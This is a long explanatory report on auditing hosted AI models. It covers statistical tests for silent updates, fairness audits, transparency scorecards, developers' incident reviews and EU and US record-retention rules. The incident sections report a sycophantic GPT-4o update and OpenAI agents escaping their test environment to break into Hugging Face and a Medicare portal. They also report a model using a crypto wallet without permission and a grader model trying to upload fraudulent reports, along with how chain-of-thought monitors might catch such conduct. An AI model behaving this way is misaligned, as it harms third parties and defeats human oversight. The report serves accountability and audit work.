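A refusal rate records only whether each response is a refusal, which discards most of the information in what the model wrote. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text itself. It takes two sets of responses to the same prompts and counts how often two responses have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If one model wrote both sets, a response should resemble those in the other set about as much as those in its own.

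Suppose responses are 50 tokens long and two responses from January match in 30 positions on average, as do two from June. If a January response and a June response match in only 24 on average, the distance between the sets is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 12 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can repeatedly mix the January and June responses, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance.

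With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, this test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had quantized a model or added a hidden watermark to its output. It was less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. It could also detect additional training on computer code using only the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, so an auditor may not need to guess which subject an update concerns.

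In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model served by a particular company) that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare outputs. Eleven endpoints gave outputs detectably different from the originals', and some differed more than a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. The tests don't show whether the endpoints had changed over time or whether their answers were worse.

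Other tests need only one response per prompt. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that ranks each API response among about 100 that the auditor generates with a reference copy of the model. If the API is serving the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how probable each API response is under the claimed model, so the auditor doesn't have to generate the 100 responses.

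These methods are promising for retrospective audits because they work with ordinary prompts. An auditor might be able to apply them to an organisation's old conversations if the model's weights are public and the exact prompts survive, including any that the provider added. Outsiders can't run the original version of a closed model, so they need responses that somebody saved at the earlier date.

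#### Tracking token probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities, usually as logarithms. An auditor can detect small changes much faster from these probabilities than from the text. If the probability of starting an answer with "Yes" rises from 60% to 62%, an auditor who can see only the answers needs more than 9,000 of them at each date to detect the change reliably.

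The reported probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average them over many requests and test whether the averages have changed. Each request sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token. In experiments on models they had altered themselves, the test could detect a single step of additional training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they used, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

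One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same, though most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host such models.

The researchers could not confirm the changes. They contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Random variation is unlikely to explain many of the 37 changes because the researchers set a strict threshold, but they may have missed smaller changes. At least one change was probably trivial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

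They found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result, because their monitoring had ended by December 2025 and Facchini's two main rounds were a year apart.

In one study, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token probabilities. Providers can also restrict this kind of monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI set a 16-token minimum output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so the one-token request used for this monitoring no longer worked there.

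#### Prompts on the border between two answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a test that uses few tokens and works on endpoints that return only text. They set the model's randomness to its minimum, so that it nearly always picks the most probable token. Then they search for short prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most probable. When the model receives such a prompt repeatedly, it switches between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives only one of them.

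The researchers use five of these prompts and send each one three times per check. If the model has not changed and both answers are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen with all five prompts in about one check in a thousand.

In one study, researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Most of the endpoints in the study were inexpensive, so eight out of 53 is a poor estimate of how often the leading companies change their main models.

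A positive result from any of these tests shows that the output has changed, but not why or whether the change matters. *API-TAIL* cites experiments in which different software for running a model altered the output even though the weights and settings were the same. A test that checks only the first token can also miss a change that makes answers shorter. Auditors can use a cheap test to find out when something changed, then compare refusals, accuracy or differences between groups before and after that date.

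### Checking whether an update changed fairness

An update can change many individual decisions without changing the difference between groups. Suppose a model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, and after an update it approves the same share of each group but different people. The gap is still 10 percentage points. An auditor who required every answer to stay the same would reject this update, although the original finding about the gap would still be correct.

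Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study when an auditor can approve updates in advance. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and says which kinds of model it may use next. The auditor then looks for models of those kinds that have the same gap between groups as the current one. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible if the owner chooses from a finite list of models, however long, but not for every infinite set. The theory is hard to apply to today's hosted models, because customers and outside auditors usually don't know what the provider may switch to. The approach also protects only the property that the auditor chose. For example, an update that approved 15% of men and 5% of women would preserve a 10-point gap even if the previous model had approved far more people of both sexes.

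More often, an auditor has to compare the gap before and after an update that has already happened. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead even when the auditor has both versions and tests them on the same new cases.

Suppose the old version identifies 50% of the people it should in each group, so the true gap is zero. In a sample, the two rates will almost never be exactly equal. The auditor records the size of the gap regardless of which group did better, so chance differences can't cancel out. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap averages about 2 points. If the new version has a true gap of 5 points, chance adds only 0.04 points to the measured gap on average, because sample differences rarely reverse the gap's direction.

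| | True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 points | 1.99 points |
| New version | 5 points | 5.04 points |
| Increase | 5 points | 3.05 points |

On average, the auditor would report only about three fifths of the real increase. Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate steadier, but it remains about 2 points too low. More people in each period would reduce the error.

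The choice of statistical method also affects how often an audit reaches a conclusion and how often that conclusion is wrong. In one set of simulations, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits, each of which could conclude that the gap had grown, had shrunk or had changed by no more than half a point. With one common method for calculating a 95% interval, only 81 audits reached a conclusion, and three of those were wrong. Another method gave intervals of the same width on the same data, but 419 audits reached a conclusion and 43 of those were wrong, including 13 that found a reduction that had not happened. An organisation that wanted a clear answer might prefer the second method, even though its conclusions were wrong almost three times as often.

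Comparing a model's old and new versions on new cases requires a working copy of the old version. By Facchini's second round, three of the four original models were no longer available where the first audit had used them, so an auditor could not have made this comparison for them.

### Linking a safety evaluation to the model in use

Outsiders would need fewer detection tests if providers published reliable information about which version they were serving. AI companies often publish safety evaluations with a new model, and customers and regulators rely on them. To know whether an evaluation applies to a particular answer, they need a chain of custody, an externally checkable link between the model the company evaluated and the model it served.

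Abraham and Bucknall's 2026 Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models and seven that mainly host other companies' models. The nine averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Two of the nine, Cohere and AI21, appear to have had a maximum of 35 because the questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to them.

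| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results expressed as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can call | 1 of 9, partly |
| A way to trace a response to the evaluation of the served version | 0 of 9 |
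| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which snapshot produced them. API customers could select snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. If a claimant complained about an answer from that snapshot, an auditor could find OpenAI's published refusal figures but could not establish that they described the same model.

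Anthropic came closest to linking its evaluation results to the model it released. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, the report gives the highest score across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. That score is useful for judging the worst case, but an auditor can't treat it as a measurement of the model that customers used.

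The API returns a model name with each response. Even if that name exactly matches the name of the model the company evaluated, outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the same, so the auditor has to rely on the provider's word.

The link is harder to establish when another company hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how it had quantized its models. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a code calculated from its contents, and customers can still call old versions. An auditor who has recorded the code can check later that the version is the same. This suggests that technical difficulty isn't the main obstacle.

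Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking for silent updates. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which had one of the highest transparency scores, explicitly prohibits certain kinds of benchmarking. The other five forbid using their services to develop competing products. Read narrowly, those clauses might not cover an independent audit, in which case fewer than six providers restrict benchmarking.

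One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The Scorecard also counts only what an outsider can find in public documents or through ordinary use of an API, so a provider receives no points for even a complete internal record of its versions. Meta's low score is especially uncertain because its API was closed to the general public for part of the study.

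*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers a much wider range of disclosures, from training data to effects on the economy. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but all six returning companies for which they list a change also scored lower, by 2 to 37 points.

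The two rankings differ considerably. AI21 was among the top three companies in the Index, with 66 points, but second from last in the Scorecard. OpenAI ranked first in the Scorecard but second from last in the Index among the six companies assessed every year since 2023. An auditor who wants to date a change in a model's behaviour shouldn't rely on a general transparency score, because a company can publish a lot about how it built a model and very little about which version it is serving.

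## AI developers' own investigations after the fact

Outsiders can detect that a hosted model has changed, but they can rarely find out why. The developer has a better chance because it holds the training records, change logs and user conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several reviews of problems with their models. These resemble case reports in medicine, where a doctor describes one patient in detail. Such a report can establish that something happened and suggest a cause, but it can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed or unpublished.

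Four dates make the reviews easier to compare. The last column counts the days from the first known start to the disclosure.

| Case | Start | Detection | Fix | Disclosure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | 2 May (full account) | 8 |
| Three faults in serving Claude | 5 August 2025 (earliest fault) | Early September | 2–18 September | 17 September (full account) | 43 |
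| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March 2026 (earliest change) | User reports from early March | 7, 10 and 20 April | 23 April | 50 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 12 May 2026 (first trace) | Late May, 27 June or 19 July | OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July | 21 July | 70 |
| Medicare data portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Agency's repairs under way by 14 September | 10 September (to the agency) | 83 |

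### Updates that made models worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this behaviour. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward the model during training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

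The review drew on test scores, a small user trial and expert testers' impressions. The scores and the trial looked good, but some testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the disagreement without the review, although notes from the time would be stronger evidence of it.

OpenAI's launch tests for the update did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI could partly make up for this afterwards by running a new test on both the update and the previous version, which it still had. Working out which version a particular user had would be harder. OpenAI released the update over two days, changed the system prompt late on 27 April, and then took about 24 hours to restore the old model. A conversation from 28 April could therefore have come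 from the new model with the revised prompt or from the old model. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

The faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 were harder to recognise because they affected only some requests. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the poor answers at first looked like normal variation. One fault was in request routing, another was a misconfiguration that corrupted the output, and the third came from software that prepares the model to run on a particular type of chip. Anthropic's tests missed the faults, and its engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary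 of the company's account.

Anthropic first gave end dates that were too early for some customers. Its status notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, listed two faults as ending on 4 and 5 September. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second fault had also affected another model, Opus 3. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the routing repair to 16 September on Google's cloud service and 18 September on Amazon's. The Amazon repair came a day after Anthropic had published its review and marked the incident as resolved. An auditor who relied on the first notice could have treated two weeks of possibly faulty answers on Amazon's service as normal.

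In the passages of the review that Willison quotes, Anthropic also explains that its privacy controls limited engineers' view of users' conversations. The people looking for the faults therefore couldn't simply read the bad answers. There are good reasons for these controls, since users tell chatbots about their health, work and families. But an investigation may then depend on the users who choose to report a conversation, and they may not be typical.

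User reports mattered again in 2026, when people complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour.
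- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter answers, which reduced the quality of its code.

Because these changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The same mixing of versions produced the misleading 16% in the benefits office. Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected.

Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the faults at first. Many were not using the public version of the tool, and two unrelated experiments hid the idle-session bug from them. Staff took over a week to find and confirm that bug's cause. The company thanked the users who had submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples for making the repairs possible.

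To investigate the shorter answers, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than it had used before launch. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic also gave the code that had introduced the idle-session bug to an automated reviewer, which found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug was introduced, so this result is weaker evidence that the company should have caught the bug at the time.

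LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for silently degrading Claude Code for seven weeks before explaining why. The criticism fits the bug of 26 March better than the change of 4 March, which Anthropic had explained to users inside the product. In its own explanation, published five days before the article, Anthropic said that it began investigating in early March, but that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It had also opened a social media account to explain product decisions in more depth.

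### The Hugging Face intrusion

People outside an AI company don't see most of what its models do during internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May. One internal team noticed warning signs in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July.

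OpenAI disclosed its involvement within two days if the count starts at the July alert, but took about eight weeks if it starts in late May. The 16-entry timeline in its summary omits the June alert, which appears in the longer technical report. OpenAI does concede in the summary that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. An auditor comparing how quickly companies disclose incidents should therefore check how each one defines detection.

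OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had stored the agents' actions, outputs and chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while reasoning about a task. Investigators could see that some agents had questioned whether their actions were authorised, and that others had refused to join in. Without the chain of thought, they would have had much less evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

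Other evidence was missing because OpenAI had not run its software for monitoring the chain of thought on these evaluations. In early July, staff also rebuilt an internal system that agents had been using to leave each other messages, which erased the messages. The stored transcripts probably preserved many of them. Still, staff repairing a system should copy its contents first, because an urgent repair can destroy evidence before anyone realises that it matters.

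OpenAI later tested its monitors on the stored material and concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable. OpenAI had improved its monitor at recognising this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, and the improvements may have drawn partly on the same material used in the test. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff had received one and let the evaluation continue.

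OpenAI re-ran a small set of tasks on which another internal model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Re-running tasks is a good way to check whether a fix works, but only for kinds of misbehaviour the company has already found.

### Searching the logs for other cases

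OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, according to its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company later concluded that the agents had resorted to unauthorised methods because their tasks were hard, which gave it a reason to look for similar behaviour on tasks unrelated to security.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes how OpenAI is working backwards, month by month, through about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation logs. After a broad search, AI models narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators examine what remains. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. Few outside auditors could afford to repeat it, even if OpenAI gave them the logs.

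Each round of filtering can lose real cases. If the broad search and the three AI passes each kept 95% of the genuine incidents that reached them, only about 81% (0.95⁴) would reach a human investigator. To estimate the losses, OpenAI could have people read a sample of the rejected runs. But if one run in a million contains an incident, 10,000 randomly chosen runs would probably contain none, so a better sample would include many runs that the filters only narrowly rejected.

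By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of the organisation's services, and says it sends a notice when in doubt. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that the model obtained private information. The search covers OpenAI's research environment, so it can't show how often agents exceeded their instructions while working for customers.

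#### The Medicare data portal

The best-documented of these cases is a breach at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's account with the recipient's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses the released messages to build a timeline.

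On 19 June, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister made the breach public about two weeks after the email and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

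OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information. This deserves some weight, because the company had a record of the agent's activity. The agency's own server logs would be a better check, since they don't depend on OpenAI's search.

OpenAI documented the breach up to 54 days after it happened, and the email followed at least 29 days later, 83 days after the breach. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company has said the wider review could take months because of the amount of data. That may explain the wait until August, but it does not explain the next four weeks well, though some of that time may have gone into confirming what had happened.

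OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did not defend the delay before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "We also should have handled our response better," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The company had already apologised in September and named four Australian public bodies whose websites its models had accessed without authorisation. By 10 October, it had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, and the total is a minimum because the review is unfinished.

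#### The cases OpenAI has published

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page as of 16 October. The earliest dates from January 2026 and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model considered in its chain of thought whether it was allowed to use a cryptocurrency wallet, then used it without permission on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.

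The concentration of cases in May and June may reflect a real increase in misbehavior, since OpenAI was training new research models then. But OpenAI may also have searched that period more thoroughly because it already knew that the Hugging Face agents had begun misbehaving in May. To compare months, an auditor would need to know how many runs took place in each one and what share of them OpenAI had searched. Without those figures, even finding no cases from 2025 would be little evidence of how agents behaved that year.

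In the latest case, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI also uses AI models to narrow its search for past incidents. Those models do a different job and may be reliable at it, but the case is a good reason for people to check a sample of what the models reject.

Outsiders have found at least one incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI replied that the industry lacked standards for disclosing such incidents and that it was "past time" to define them (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*). About two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin,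 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Outsiders can use public traces like those on the wiki to check roughly how complete a company's disclosures are. If outsiders independently found 20 incidents and the company had already published 15 of them, its list would probably be fairly complete for incidents that leave public traces. One undisclosed case is too few to estimate what share is missing. An agent that read a private file might also leave no trace that an outsider could find.

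Anthropic's review was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the same Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The strength of this evidence depends on how many transcripts Anthropic searched, over what period and with what method. Finding no incidents involving one country's government systems also doesn't rule out incidents elsewhere.

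### Errors in training

A company can discover a mistake in a model's training after releasing the model. Users are unlikely to notice, because the released model doesn't suddenly change. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community website, describes such a disclosure by OpenAI on 7 May 2026. The company used automated detection to find the error, listed the affected models, and had three AI safety organisations, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, review the matter. Customers were already using the models, and OpenAI did not tell them to stop.

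To find an error like this, investigators need the training records as well as the finished model. An auditor who relies on a model's original safety report should also look for later corrections, because the developer may have learned only after writing it that the training had not gone as described. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, helps only if that version didn't have the same error.

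### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can check a company's interpretation of its logs. According to OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research investigated why the models in the Hugging Face incident misbehaved, and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. This makes the explanation more credible than OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI's larger list of incidents may still be incomplete, because outside reviewers can't assess logs that nobody has searched or shown them.

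The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and used some deception. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, which offers some reassurance about the logs. The catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a catalogue.

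Anthropic has tested a way to let outsiders study ordinary conversations without handing them over. Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study using about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The researchers received privacy-protected aggregate findings. Anthropic limited its review of their work to accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and information that could help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish inconvenient results. An auditor could use a similar arrangement to measure how often a known problem occurred, but would need individual transcripts to reconstruct a single incident.

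## Retention rules and what AI developers keep

OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done months earlier because it still had the logs. Other organisations may have deleted theirs by the time anyone asks for them. A retention period is how long an organisation must keep a record, or chooses to keep it, before deleting it. Laws that set retention periods mostly require organisations to keep documents describing a system for years, but records of what the system did in particular cases for only months, if at all.

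### Documents for ten years, logs for six months

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, so the benefits office's overpayment score would probably qualify. The Act distinguishes the provider, which releases a system under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If the office bought its score from a software company, the company would be the provider and the office would be the deployer.

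Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, its quality-management documentation, and any decisions by the outside bodies that certify some systems available to national authorities for ten years after release. Continued use doesn't extend this period, so if a company releases a system in 2028 and a customer uses it until 2042, the company may discard the documents in 2038. If the company goes bankrupt before the ten years are up, national law determines how the documents stay available.

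The rules on logs require much less. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its use. But the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the input for each search that found a match but need not include the input for other searches, so an auditor might be unable to re-run the others to look for people the system missed. For a benefits score, the Act doesn't list the system's version, the inputs or the cut-off as required contents, although a regulator could argue that nobody can monitor the system without them.

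Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. In both cases the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so six months will sometimes be too short. For example, an office whose claimants have a year to appeal would struggle to justify deleting the logs after six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The requirement covers only logs under the organisation's control, so an office that uses the score through the supplier's website may have no logs to keep.

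None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the law entered into force in late July 2026, three days after publication. The Omnibus did not change the ten-year and six-month periods, but it lets somewhat larger companies use the simplified technical documentation already available to small and medium-sized ones. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit the Act's duties for regulated products because other EU laws already give equal protection. The duties it can limit include those on documentation and logs.

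### Systems that were already running

Many systems that most need a retrospective audit were in use before these rules existed. The EU AI Act's Article 111 exempts high-risk systems released before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. When the Omnibus postponed the start date, it moved this cut-off too, so a recruitment tool released in early 2027 will now be exempt.

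The exemption covers a type of system, including copies sold later. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to new customers in 2032 without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore start using a system in 2032 that the Act doesn't require anyone to log.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the benefits office has used its score since 2020 and the design doesn't change significantly after December 2027, the Act will not have required any logs for the first ten years. Other laws may have required them, but an auditor can't assume so.

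A regulator needs a history of an old system's changes to decide whether it is exempt, but a company that believes it is exempt has no duty under these provisions to keep that history. An unannounced update could therefore end the exemption and leave no evidence of the change.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the provider to document the model's training, testing and evaluation results and keep the documentation up to date, which a provider could do by overwriting the old text. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and the representative, rather than the provider, must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Providers of open-source models are exempt from Article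 54 unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and this Code prevents the overwriting. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after they release the model. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have started the ten years when the company withdrew the model. For a model released in 2026 and withdrawn in 2030, the final wording ends the duty in 2036 instead of 2040. If the company updates the model in 2029 and counts the result as the same model, it may need to keep that update's documentation for only seven years.

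The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the ten-year period doesn't clearly apply to those records. An auditor investigating a launch like the flattering GPT-4o update might therefore find the test results but not the reasons for releasing it despite the testers' doubts.

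Developers must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the creation of the record, whichever is later. The record must include the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. The record can preserve some evidence long after the company has deleted its ordinary logs, but only if someone recognises the incident while those logs still exist.

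The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it hasn't made the promise about earlier versions. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

None of these provisions requires a company to keep a model's weights, so an auditor in 2035 could have a full description of a model that nobody can run.

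The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models they released before 2 August 2025. Three of the four models in Facchini's first funding audit date from before August 2025. Their providers have withdrawn them or plan to do so before the deadline, so the Act will probably never result in documentation for them.

### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the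 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 has the same five-year rule.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to commission an independent audit every year and keep the reports for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act has no audit requirement. Large developers must still send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These summaries could help an auditor establish when a company knew of a risk, but they are not the underlying tests.

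Under the Federal Records Act, US federal agencies may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and the retention period depends on the type of record. A score in a claimant's file would usually be kept as long as the file, but an agency may be able to class an intermediate log as a transitory record and delete it as soon as staff no longer need it. The OMB guidance of April 2025 requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI but leaves retention periods to these schedules.

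| Record | Who must keep it | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years from release | EU law from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least 6 months | EU law from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | EU representative of a non-EU provider | 10 years from release | EU law since August 2025 |
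| Earlier versions of that documentation | Signatories of the transparency chapter | 10 years from release | Voluntary EU code |
| Evaluations and safety measures of the most advanced models | Signatories of the safety chapter | At least 10 years from release | Voluntary EU code |
| Information on serious incidents | Signatories of the safety chapter | At least 5 years from the incident or record, whichever is later | Voluntary EU code |
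| Text redacted from published safety documents | Frontier developers | 5 years | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
| Records of US federal agencies | The agency | Depends on the type of record | Federal Records Act |

### What frontier developers keep

Companies' own policies determine what happens to most chatbot conversations. Companies revise these policies often, so an auditor needs the version that applied when the conversation took place.

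In June 2025, OpenAI's stated practice was to keep ChatGPT conversations until users deleted them, then remove them from its systems within 30 days. It normally removed API customers' prompts and responses after 30 days. Under the consumer terms Anthropic introduced in August 2025, it would keep conversations for up to five years if users allowed it to train models on them. For other users, it would remove deleted conversations within 30 days. In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default, but Google could keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

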